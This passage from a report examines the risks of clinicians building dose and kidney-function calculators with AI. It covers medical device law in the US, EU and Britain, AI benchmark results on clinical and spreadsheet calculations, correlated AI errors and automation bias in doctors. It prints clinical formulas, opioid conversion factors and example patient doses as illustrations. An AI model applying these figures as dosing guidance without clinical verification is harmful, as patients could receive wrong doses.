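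The ward doctor could say the same about a dose spreadsheet that has one user, one multiplication and one division. That spreadsheet belongs in Tier 3 under the written definition, because it directly influences how much medicine a child gets, but it would fall in Tier 1 under the reasoning that Ong and colleagues apply to their own calculator. Nobody else has to look at a Tier 1 tool, so nobody else would have a chance to notice that the spreadsheet lacks a maximum dose.

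In Tier 1 the main safeguard is the builder's own testing, which worked badly for Panko's students. Clinicians may do better at checking AI-written code, since it is in a sense someone else's work. But the clinician also wrote the request, and a builder who forgot the maximum dose when asking for the tool will probably forget it again when testing.

In defence of Ong and colleagues, subtracting one date from another is trivial, and they reviewed the code and its results before using the calculator. Any calendar can confirm the answer, and a doctor who knows the patient would probably notice a gap that was wrong by a month. The same defence doesn't apply to the ward doctor's spreadsheet, because an overdose may not look wrong to someone who doesn't know the medicine has a maximum dose. Tiers based on how much harm a wrong answer could do, and how easily the user would notice it, would separate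 the two tools better.

Ong and colleagues warn that overconfident beginners may feel sure of a tool while problems they don't understand build up in its code. Yet builders seem to decide for themselves which tier a tool belongs in, so an overconfident builder may also decide that nobody else needs to check it. The paper's text requires a second reviewer for Tier 2, but the accompanying table requires only the builder's own testing, with review by a professional developer optional.

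A tool can also change tiers without anyone changing the code. Ong and colleagues say the checks should increase when a personal tool gains more users. A doctor who emails a spreadsheet to a colleague may not think to arrange a review.

### Medical device law in the United States

A spreadsheet for patient care, unlike one for budgeting, may legally be a medical device. American and British regulators both decide this by the purpose its maker intends, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The same test applies to a large hospital system and to a file with two formulas.

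American law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must meet four criteria, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction on 29 January. Critics had argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions that weren't in the law, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington.

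The FDA doesn't discuss a calculator like the ward doctor's in that guidance, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| To fall outside the definition, software must | The ward doctor's spreadsheet |
|---|---|
| Not process medical images, or signals from tests or monitors | Meets this, because it uses only a weight |
| Display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's details or a guideline | Meets this |
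| Offer a health professional recommendations without giving a specific directive | Doubtful, because it gives a single volume |
| Let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software | Probably meets this if the formulas and the source of the dose are visible and there is time to read them |

The doubt about the single volume may not matter much. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce its rules for devices. One of its examples is software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from details such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same software predicted the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device. The agency thinks people rely too heavily on automated suggestions when they have no time to examine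 them. A spreadsheet for doses during a resuscitation would therefore be much harder to exempt than one for routine prescriptions.

The FDA is also lenient about simple calculations that medical schools teach and clinicians routinely use. *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives body mass index and a baby's estimated delivery date as examples. The injection calculator closely resembles the delivery date estimator. The ward doctor's spreadsheet is harder to classify, because the same policy lists software that will "calculate dosage or create a dosage plan for radiation therapy" among the functions the FDA regulates. It is unclear whether "for radiation therapy" also limits "calculate dosage".

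An exception for licensed practitioners probably covers a tool that a doctor makes for personal use. Under the 2022 policy, a practitioner who makes a medical app solely for their own professional practice, and doesn't promote it for general use, is not a manufacturer. The doctor therefore doesn't have to register with the FDA, list the app or apply for approval before using it.

The FDA gives the example of a doctor who creates an app that records a patient's heartbeat through an electrode attached to a smartphone. The doctor and others in the same group practice may give the app to their patients. The doctor becomes a manufacturer if they distribute the app and intend it for general use by other physicians. It is unclear from the policy whether a large hospital counts as a group practice.

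This exception could cover one of Pearl's suggestions, an app that tells patients with high blood pressure what to do about their home readings. The app doesn't qualify for the exclusion, which is only for tools that support health professionals, but a doctor who made it only for their own practice might not have to register it. The exception depends on who uses the app, so it may cover quite a risky tool but not a harmless one that its maker promotes to other hospitals.

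A doctor who shares a tool widely can't expect to pass responsibility to the AI company. Under the FDA's policy, when one person specifies a medical app and another only writes it, the person who specified it is normally the manufacturer. The FDA had human developers in mind, but a clinician who describes a calculator to an AI model is in much the same position as the person who specifies an app.

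### Medical device law in Europe and Britain

The European Union has no equally simple exception for a doctor's own tools. *Advice on the production and sharing of Software in a Medical Context* (Chalkley, Guy and colleagues, 2024) summarises the EU rule for devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. The institution must work under a suitable quality management system, a documented way of controlling how staff design, test and change a device. It must also review how the device performs in use and correct any problems.

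The institution must also justify making a device instead of buying one by showing that no available product does the job well enough. Saving money is not a sufficient reason. The builders' argument about neglected needs therefore becomes a legal condition. The injection calculator might meet it, because Ong and colleagues say that the few online date calculators didn't do what they needed. A hospital that could buy a good dose calculator would have trouble justifying the ward doctor's.

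Devices that institutions make under the EU exemption must still meet the basic safety requirements, according to guidance for Northern Ireland (MHRA, 2021) that the regulator has since withdrawn. MHRA's *Introduction* (2026) to its newer guidance for Great Britain confirms that Northern Ireland still follows EU guidance on this exemption.

In Great Britain, a dose calculator is fairly clearly a medical device. NIHR's *SaMD Guidance Document* (2024), from the country's health research funder, gives an app that calculates an individual's medication dose as an example. Chalkley and colleagues count a spreadsheet formula as software and say that software used to influence clinical decisions is a medical device. By that standard, even the injection calculator may be a medical device, although Ong and colleagues mark regulation as not applicable to Tier 1.

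The regulator's examples come close to the ward doctor's case. According to MHRA's *Illustrative examples* (2026), an NHS trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals, can use the exemption for an antibiotic dose calculator it develops, provided that only its own health professionals use it, and only on its premises. If the trust gives software to patients to use at home, the full device regulations apply. They would presumably apply if patients used the Cataract Calendar's website at home, but might not if staff printed the schedule in the hospital.

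A GP practice can also use the exemption, as the MHRA's *General information on the Health Institution Exemption* (2026) explains. But an institution can't transfer a device to another legal entity, even as a gift. If the ward doctor emails the spreadsheet to a friend at another trust, the spreadsheet loses the exemption. The regulations contain no exemption for general devices such as software, so institutions rely on the MHRA's long-standing guidance while the agency prepares formal rules.

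That guidance has no separate exemption for a tool that one clinician makes for personal use. The exemption applies to the institution. Under MHRA's *Leading practice guidelines* (2026), the hospital should, among other things, search for commercial alternatives, keep technical documents and a central record of the devices it makes, and publish a declaration about them. It should also tell patients that it made the device and obtain their consent. These precautions are reasonable for new equipment, but it is hard to imagine anyone taking all of them for a tool with two formulas.

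England has separate safety standards for health IT, which cover a wider range of software than device law. DCB0129 applies to those who make a system and DCB0160 to organisations that deploy it. Both were mandatory when Chalkley and colleagues described them in February 2024. Under DCB0160, a hospital that adopts a tool from elsewhere must consider hazards in its own setting, such as a ward that stocks a liquid medicine in a different strength from the one the tool assumes. A home-made calculator could fall under these standards even if it isn't a medical device.

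### Whether anyone would notice

Regulators have few ways to find a calculator used on a single ward. A doctor who qualifies for the American exception doesn't register anything with the FDA. The MHRA says it has "limited visibility" of devices that British health institutions make for themselves, because the regulations don't require institutions to register them.

In the MHRA's survey, 87% of respondents used an internal system for reporting incidents, but only 24% used the Yellow Card scheme, through which the MHRA collects reports of problems with medicines and devices. A hospital could therefore find and fix a fault in a home-made tool without the regulator hearing about it.

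The survey probably describes the best-run part of this activity. Of those who answered the question, 90% said they had a quality management system for making devices, and 73% said they knew of no safety or quality problems with the devices. A doctor who asked a chatbot for a spreadsheet between patients is unlikely to have such a system or to have answered the survey. Even among survey respondents, 22% of those who didn't use the exemption said one reason was that they hadn't heard of it.

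The law has more effect once a tool leaves the ward. A company that wants to sell the ward doctor's calculator, or a hospital that wants to adopt it officially, has good reason to ask who tested it and whether it is a medical device. While the file stays on one doctor's computer, the hospital can't record it centrally or arrange a review unless the doctor mentions it.

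## Whether AI makes fewer errors than a clinician, or different ones

Panko's error rates come from research on people, who get distracted and forget things. An AI model may fail for other reasons and at other rates, so finding out how often AI-written calculators are wrong requires testing AI, not putting 3.9% into Panko's formula. In 2026, the best models make very few errors in medical calculations when a question tells them everything they need, but they do much worse when they have to work out what somebody meant.

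### How each kind of error can still get in

AI should reduce mechanical slips the most. A model is unlikely to refer to the wrong cell in a spreadsheet with two formulas, and Excel does the arithmetic. But the ward doctor still has to type the strength of the liquid into the chat. If the doctor types 42 milligrams per millilitre instead of 24, the model will build the wrong strength into an otherwise correct spreadsheet, unless it points out that the medicine doesn't come in that strength.

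Logic errors can come from the model or from an outdated source. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of methadone, an opioid. Doctors compare opioids by converting each daily dose into an equivalent amount of morphine. For high doses of methadone, American federal guidance from 2016 used a conversion factor of 12, but the current guidance uses 4.7. A daily dose of 100 milligrams therefore converts to 1,200 milligrams of morphine under the old rule and 470 under the new one. Some American states still seem to follow the old rule, so a model that searches the web could find either.

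AI's effect on omissions is harder to predict. If the ward doctor doesn't mention the 1,000-milligram maximum dose, a model trained on information about the medicine might add the limit or prompt the doctor for it. Excel would do neither, so AI could prevent the error that worried Panko most. But the model could also build the calculator as requested, without the limit. No known study has measured how often models fill in a missing limit when a clinician requests a calculator.

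### A kidney calculator that runs perfectly

The kidneys remove many medicines from the body, so doctors often lower the dose when a patient's kidneys work poorly. One common way to estimate kidney function is the Cockcroft-Gault equation, which gives the rate at which the kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine from the blood:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine)

Age is in years, weight in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. The answer is in millilitres per minute, and for women it is multiplied by 0.85.

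Ye and colleagues reprint the case of an 87-year-old man who is 163 centimetres tall, weighs 48 kilograms and has a creatinine level of 1.4. His clearance is 53 × 48 ÷ 100.8, or about 25.

"Weight" can mean the patient's actual weight, an ideal weight based on height and sex, or an adjusted weight between the two, usually the ideal weight plus 40% of the difference. This man's ideal weight is 59.6 kilograms, and using it would raise his clearance to 31. If a medicine's dose changes at 30, he would get the wrong dose.

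The question for this case includes three sentences on which weight to use: the actual weight if the patient is underweight, the lower of the actual and ideal weights if the patient's body mass index is normal, and the adjusted weight if the patient is overweight. A doctor who just asks for "a Cockcroft-Gault calculator" leaves that choice to the model.

A doctor who asks for "a kidney function calculator" also leaves the choice of equation to the model. The main alternative is CKD-EPI, which doctors generally use to diagnose kidney disease, while the dosing instructions for many medicines rely on Cockcroft-Gault. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9, the 2021 version of CKD-EPI is:

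filtration rate = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

This equation does not use weight and gives a result for a standard body size. The table compares the 87-year-old with a hypothetical man of the same age, height and creatinine level who weighs 95 kilograms.

| What the calculator uses | Man of 48 kg | Man of 95 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Cockcroft-Gault, actual weight | **25** | 50 |
| Cockcroft-Gault, ideal weight | 31 | 31 |
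| Cockcroft-Gault, adjusted weight | 29 | **39** |
| CKD-EPI | 49 | 49 |

The bold figures follow the weight rule in the question. The others are all believable, and each comes from a correctly calculated formula. Somebody who checked the CKD-EPI calculator against the published equation would find nothing wrong, even if the ward needed Cockcroft-Gault.

*From Scores to Steps* (2025) lists confusion between these two equations among the errors that language models can make in medical calculations. Another is leaving out the factor of 0.85 for women. A woman with the same measurements as the 87-year-old has a clearance of 21, but a calculator without that factor would show 25.

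Clinicians could also use the calculator on the wrong patients. Cockcroft-Gault is for adults, but it gives a healthy-looking 116 for a ten-year-old who weighs 32 kilograms and has a creatinine level of 0.5. Unless the doctor or the model adds an age limit, someone on a children's ward could use it. A mistake in units would be easier to notice. British laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, so the man's 1.4 would appear as 124. Entering 124 would give a clearance of 0.3, which no doctor would believe.

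### Tests of AI-written formulas and spreadsheets

*Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025) reports the last of the tests behind Thorne and Collins's forecast, a set of tasks called FLARE. Thorne gave it to about 20 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Each model had one attempt at each task, and six tasks counted towards the overall score. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones he tested.

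| Task | Weight in the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find and fix four errors in formulas about triangles | 1.5 | Best model got 3 of 8 points |
| Calculate monthly interest by the "bank method" | 1.0 | Four models right |
| Reformat and sort a list of names | 1.5 | Three models right |
| Write a formula for a rolling average | 1.0 | About half right |
| Calculate BiEntropy, a measure of disorder in a string of digits | 2.0 | A few models right on all three strings |
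| Solve a logic puzzle about astronauts' jobs | 1.0 | No model right |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 0.667 out of 1, and the lowest was 0.073. The models did better on Panko's Wall task, which didn't count towards the score. Of the 20 models in Thorne's results, 16 produced the correct bids, compared with 45 of the 72 students in Panko's first Wall experiment. Thorne used slightly different prices. The models may also have seen the problem in training, because researchers have written about it since the 1990s.

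Errors can be hard to define, and some of those counted in the interest task were probably disagreements about an ambiguous instruction. Thorne first describes the bank method as treating every month as 30 days, but later as using the actual number of days. For a loan of £10,000 at 6%, interest for January is £50.00 under the first description and £51.67 under the second. Thorne accepted formulas of both kinds, but several models lost marks for dividing the annual rate by 12, which gives the same answer as the 30-day method for a whole month.

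A much harder test from October 2026 suggests that interpretation is now the main problem. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch. An agent's numbers counted as right only if it answered every question about the spreadsheet correctly, and one spreadsheet had 130 questions. The top agents solved most of the easy tasks. The best agent got the numbers right on 59% of tasks of medium difficulty or above, and on 45% of the hardest tasks.

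Poeltl and colleagues identified the main cause of each failure. Agents misread the instructions in 44% of cases and showed poor professional judgment in 28%, as when one agent paid staff their full monthly salary twice a month. Only 11% of failures came from building the spreadsheet incorrectly after understanding the task, such as including 45 loan payments instead of 46. Among the Claude and GPT agents, misreading and poor judgment accounted for 85% of failures.

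Aurigemma and Panko saw a similar pattern in students, whose errors mostly began with a wrong plan. But the financial tasks are far larger than a dose calculator. The hardest would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. The ward doctor's two formulas are closer to the easy tasks, which the agents did well.

A clinician might instead ask AI about a spreadsheet that a colleague left behind. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested this with 70 requests from professionals, eight of them in healthcare. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met every requirement in 38.3% of attempts. One public task asked for the codes identifying patients who hadn't left home for over four weeks, and a failed attempt didn't list all eight codes. The professionals based their requests on work that AI had already failed to do for them, so the low score doesn't reflect performance on ordinary requests.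 The score is also weak evidence of how well AI writes formulas, because the test graded only answers to questions about existing files.

Clinicians can also ask for a script or web app instead of a spreadsheet. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (Cheng, 2026) argues that models handle program code better than spreadsheet formulas because they learned from huge amounts of public code, while most formulas are hidden inside files. That is plausible, but Cheng sells spreadsheet software and worked with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The difference may no longer matter much for a short calculator.

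FrontierCode, one of the best-known coding tests, measures whether the people who maintain a software project would accept an AI's change to it. It was made by the company Cognition. On version 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published when it released the model in November 2026. This doesn't mean that half of the model's calculations are wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that an earlier version graded style and fit with the project's conventions as well as whether the code worked. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition describe correct code as "table stakes", something they now take for granted. A maintainer could reject a ward calculator because it is badly written, even if it gives the right dose.

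### Tests of clinical calculation

The standard test of AI on clinical calculators is MedCalc-Bench, released in 2024. A model must find the right details in a patient's notes and use them to calculate one of 55 results, such as a stroke risk score or a creatinine clearance. Models scored poorly for a long time, partly because the answer key contained errors.

The original researchers had used GPT-4 to extract details from the notes and their own scripts to calculate the answers. Ye and colleagues used a newer model to recalculate each answer five times. They concluded that at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin.

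Doctors then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves. They agreed with the new answer 37 times and the original 10 times. Four leading models tested in February 2026 scored 62% to 70% against the original answers and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones.

The scripts contained errors too. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports more than 20 across the 55 calculators. A misspelling of "liver disease" in one script meant no patient received points for it. In another, the CKD-EPI equation for men used 0.7, the figure for women, instead of 0.9, which would change the 87-year-old man's result from 49 to 36. The scripts had passed peer review at a major AI conference, and other researchers had used them for more than a year.

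The scripts are a reminder that the alternatives to AI-written calculators also contain errors. They don't give a clear human error rate, because it is unclear whether AI helped write them, and a few of the 20 were outdated formulas or display faults. But they are probably closer to what a busy clinician would write than Panko's wall bids are.

Krohn-Grimberghe also found that models did much better when the question included the calculator's rules. One mid-range model, GLM-4.6V, got 52% of answers right from memory and 81.5% with the rules. Krohn-Grimberghe estimated that the stronger GPT-5.2 would get 95% to 97% right with the rules, assuming it also solved everything GLM-4.6V had solved.

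A group from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had already tried giving models finished calculators. *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math* describes their study of 48 medical calculations. Models working alone were wrong about a third of the time, but with purpose-built calculators they were right more than 95% of the time. The models also did better with these calculators than when they could write and run their own code, according to *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026). This is good evidence for using a tested calculator where one exists, though the models are now old.

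Choosing the right calculator is a separate skill. In *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave models and people descriptions of clinical situations and asked which of several calculators to use. On 100 of these questions, the best model, OpenAI's o1, got 66.0% right, while two people averaged 79.5%. About half of the best models' mistakes came from misunderstanding the question. Newer models have replaced o1 and may well match or beat people, but no known study has repeated the test with them.

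The closest evidence on AI-written calculators comes from *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write a reusable program for each of the 55 calculators in a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench. They ran the programs on 1,100 cases with the correct patient details already filled in, so any wrong answer came from the program or from a mismatch with the benchmark's rules.

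| How GPT-5.5 wrote the programs | Programs that crashed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, without looking up the rules | None | 74.5% |
| From rules found online, with corrections after tests on eight examples | None | 94.9% |

Every program in the first row ran, but about a quarter of the answers were wrong, which is a concern for anyone who judges a calculator by whether it runs. Some of these errors were probably harmless, because the benchmark could reject an answer for its rounding or format. The percentages are shares of answers, not programs, so a calculator may be right for 19 patients and wrong for the twentieth. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's best model, and newer ones may do better without help.

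One remaining error in the better set of programs would have changed a patient's dose. A program that converts between steroids searched each drug's name for "cortisone" before it searched for "hydrocortisone". Since the longer name contains the shorter one, the program treated hydrocortisone as cortisone, a weaker drug. It converted 163 milligrams of hydrocortisone to 4.9 milligrams of dexamethasone, when the answer should have been about 6.1. A doctor would be very unlikely to confuse the two drugs, but could easily test the program on prednisone, get the right answer and stop there.

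When a question supplies all the inputs, the best current models hardly ever make mistakes. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on calculations that medical physicists do for radiation treatment and scans. Four of them got between 99.3% and 100% right without running code. Nusrat marked nine of those four models' 2,100 answers as wrong, but on closer reading only five contained a real error by the model. The other four followed an official report where Nusrat's questions had departed from it or left something out.

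Five errors in 2,100 answers is about 0.2%. Panko put the human error rate for simple mental work at 1% to 5% per step, and many of these calculations took several steps. No physicists took the same test, but the difference is large enough to conclude that the best models make fewer errors than people at well-specified calculations. Their rare errors can still be serious, since three of the five made a radiation dose ten times too large or too small. An AI-written calculator avoids that risk when it runs, because the computer does the arithmetic instead of the model.

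The result depends heavily on the model. Hospitals that don't want to send data to an outside company can run models with downloadable weights on their own computers. Nusrat tested five such models, which scored between 33% and 89%, though stronger ones exist. A clinician who uses whatever chatbot the hospital has approved may not be using one of the best models.

### When the same error turns up everywhere

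Panko's formula, 1 − (1 − e)^N, treats errors as independent. That was roughly true of the students' errors, but AI errors can be much more correlated. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a model misreads a request, and that a misreading makes all ten formulas in a calculator wrong. On average, 4% of formulas will be wrong, so Panko's formula gives a 34% chance that the calculator contains an error, although the real chance is 4%.

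The same connection exists between calculators, so AI may not be as safe as that suggests. In the earlier example, 25 doctors each treat 500 children. If each doctor's spreadsheet independently had a 4% chance of being wrong, about one doctor would give 500 wrong doses. If all 25 instead ask the same model for the same spreadsheet, and it misreads either every request or none, there is a 96% chance that no dose is wrong and a 4% chance that all 12,500 are. The expected number of wrong doses is still 500, but the doctors couldn't find the error by comparing spreadsheets, because all of them would give the same answer.

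Real models fall between these extremes because their answers vary and doctors phrase requests differently. One case in Nusrat's results is close to the worse extreme. In one kind of radiation treatment, the hospital measures the machine's output slightly farther from the source than the treatment point. If the distances are 101.5 and 100 centimetres, the beam is (101.5 ÷ 100)², or 1.03, times as strong at the treatment point, so the machine needs a lower setting. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out this correction in 19 of 20 calculations, which would have given patients 3% to 6.5% too much radiation.

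Claude Sonnet 5.5 was wrong 6.3% of the time across the whole test. Random errors at that rate would almost never produce 19 wrong answers out of 20 on one calculation. Five of the 19 answers stated that no correction was necessary, and the rest didn't mention one. When Nusrat asked again with the model set to reason for longer, it still left out the correction 14 times. A physicist who asked for the calculation again to check it would probably have got the same wrong answer.

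Using a different model would have helped in that case, because the four best models nearly always included the correction. But different models can make the same mistake. In the financial spreadsheet test, seven agents misread the same question and reported a company's total share capital, 933.6 million, instead of the change in it, 26.4 million.

To check the answer key, Nusrat compared two versions of the code, both written with an AI coding assistant. The second version didn't draw on the first version's code for solving the problems. The two agreed to about 15 significant figures on 60,000 questions, but both used a rule for the thickness of protective walls that differed from the official report, because both followed the same incorrect written specification. Nusrat found the mistake only by reading the report.

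The ward doctor's request is also the specification for the calculator. If 25 doctors all forget to include the maximum dose, they could use 25 different models and still get spreadsheets that all calculate a dose of 1,350 milligrams for a 90-kilogram teenager.

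## Whether clinicians trust a calculation more when AI wrote it

Panko's overconfident students judged spreadsheets they had built themselves. A clinician who asks for a calculator judges formulas that an AI model wrote, and it isn't obvious how that should affect their confidence. They may doubt the formulas more because they have no pride of authorship, or less because the calculator arrives in minutes, neatly laid out and with a fluent explanation of how it works.

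No known experiment has directly tested whether clinicians trust a calculator more when AI wrote it. Such an experiment would give clinicians the same faulty calculator, tell some that AI wrote it and others that a colleague did, and compare how many in each group catch the fault. Most of the closest research is about doctors who get advice from AI, which differs from a calculator in important ways.

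### Long, tidy spreadsheets

The closest spreadsheet evidence long predates chatbots. In 1996, Reithel, Nichols and Robinson showed people spreadsheets that were short or long and well or badly formatted, and asked how confident they were in each one's accuracy. According to Panko, people trusted the long, well-formatted spreadsheet substantially more than the others.

People trusted a long, tidy spreadsheet much more than a short one that was just as tidy. The length should have made them more suspicious, because every extra formula is another chance of an error. Formatting is a more reasonable basis for trust, since someone who is careful with the layout may also be careful with the formulas.

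Panko suggests two explanations. People may overlook how quickly small risks add up, as his students did. That would explain why length didn't put them off, but not why they found a long spreadsheet more reassuring than a short one. Or they may have seen that the long spreadsheet was too big to test easily, taken its formatting as a sign that it was sound, and stopped thinking about it. This fits the result better, though Panko offers it only as a possibility.

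*Spreadsheet Guardian* (2016) describes a similar puzzle. Its researchers tested a tool that warns people when their changes to a spreadsheet break rules set earlier. Compared with people who had the tool, those without it thought the spreadsheet was harder to maintain but were more confident that it was correct after they had changed it. The researchers suspected that an attractive layout had made participants less alert to risk, because most of them liked how the spreadsheet looked. They didn't test this by giving anyone a less attractive version.

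An AI model can make any spreadsheet attractive with no extra effort from the user. A ward doctor who asks for two formulas may also get a title, coloured input boxes, a table of sample doses and a page of notes. When a colleague had to add these by hand, they were at least weak evidence that the colleague had spent time on the file. They are almost no evidence of care when AI adds them, but a doctor who has spent years judging spreadsheets by their appearance may keep doing so.

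The accompanying explanation might have the same effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

### Whose work it feels like

The prediction that clinicians will be more sceptical assumes that they think of the AI as the author, but they may think of themselves that way. The ward doctor had the idea, described the calculation, asked for changes and perhaps named the file. Blashki, the Melbourne doctor whose apps Replit's AI agent mostly wrote, published an article headlined *I'm a GP who's built 10 apps*. An editor may have chosen the headline, but it is a natural way to talk. A clinician could easily feel proud of having built a calculator and also trust it, as a reader would, because it looks polished.

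Research on other technology makes this more likely. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) cites studies in which searching for information online inflated people's confidence in their own knowledge. It also covers the closest evidence on people who aren't professional programmers and have to judge what AI produces for them. They reportedly "eyeball" the results, and some researchers suspect, without a measurement of confidence, that this habit deepens these people's existing overconfidence in their programs.

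*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a paper by Fernandes and colleagues titled "AI makes you smarter but none the wiser". Its title expresses the general worry that people can do better work with AI without getting better at judging how good the work is.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) looked at what people are confident about. They collected 936 real examples of using AI at work from 319 people in a range of professions, who reported for each example whether they had thought critically about the task and how confident they were. Thorne and Collins drew on this survey for their forecast about spreadsheets.

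Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, separate the three kinds of confidence that the survey measured:

| Confidence in | Reported critical thinking |
|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | Less |
| Their own ability to do the task without AI | More |
| Their own ability to evaluate the AI's output | More |

The ward doctor may score high on the first two and low on the third. For example, a paediatrician who can work out a dose without help may think that AI is good at spreadsheets but have no idea how to tell a good formula from a bad one. We can't predict from the survey how these would combine. It does suggest that "trust in AI" is too blunt a measure, because people's general trust in AI didn't significantly predict how critically they thought.

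The results are also only correlations between self-reports. People confident in their own ability may be more inclined to report having thought critically, and people may reasonably think less about tasks they know AI does well. Nobody checked whether the work was right, so the survey can't show that confidence in AI led to mistakes.

When Lee and colleagues also asked people what kept them from thinking critically, the answers included time pressure and difficulty improving AI's responses in an unfamiliar subject. Both apply to a doctor who builds a calculator between patients. People were more likely to just rely on the AI when a task was routine or the stakes were low, and calculating a dose is routine even though the stakes can be high.

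### Doctors who get wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or despite better evidence. Researchers usually study it by planting errors in the output, much as spreadsheet researchers plant errors in formulas.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested this with a language model. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

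Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
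| Cases with the right top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, although nobody had to.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the other three, and the group with flawed advice still got the top diagnosis right in about six out of ten of them. So the errors misled many doctors but far from all. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other.

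*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
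|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong, although their experience was in the skill they needed to catch the error. A senior doctor using an AI-written calculator may know the medicine just as well but be a beginner at reading code.

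The ten correct suggestions at the start are the most worrying part for anyone who makes a calculator, because a doctor goes through much the same process when testing a new calculator on a few ordinary patients. It can be right each time and still fail for unusual patients.

Older medical software applies a fixed program to every patient, so it resembles a calculator more than a chatbot does. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of machines that interpret electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. When the machine wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients got unnecessary drugs as a result. Clinicians evidently overruled the machine most of the time, perhaps because they could read the recording themselves.

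*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output gets harder to verify. That is also Panko's second explanation for why people trusted long spreadsheets. If this holds for calculators, clinicians will check a sheet with two formulas more closely than a web app with hundreds of lines of code, even though the app needs more checking. Asking the AI to explain its work may not help, since the same review found that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

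### Clinicians who ignore good advice

A large trial in Kenya suggests the opposite. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of the country's primary care. About half used a record system with GPT-4o built in. The model read what they entered during a consultation and showed green if it found no problems, yellow for minor concerns and red for critical ones.

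A panel of six experienced family doctors reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

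Outright refusals can't account for most of those unjustified decisions. Even if all 232 refusals were unjustified, the clinical officer followed the advice at least partly in the other 484. In many of these, the panel presumably thought the officer should have followed more of it.

Agweyu and colleagues didn't establish why the clinical officers held back from following the AI's advice, so distrust is only one possible explanation. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes, and nobody rewarded or penalised the officers for following the advice. A patient might also have refused a test or been unable to pay for it. The overall percentages don't show whether the officers were more likely to reject unsafe advice than safe advice, as they would be if their trust were well placed.

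The type of advice probably matters too. A red alert warns clinicians of a serious problem with a plan they have just written down, so they already have an answer and some reason to defend it. The doctors in Pakistan were still diagnosing a fictional patient when they read ChatGPT's suggestions, so they may have had less to defend.

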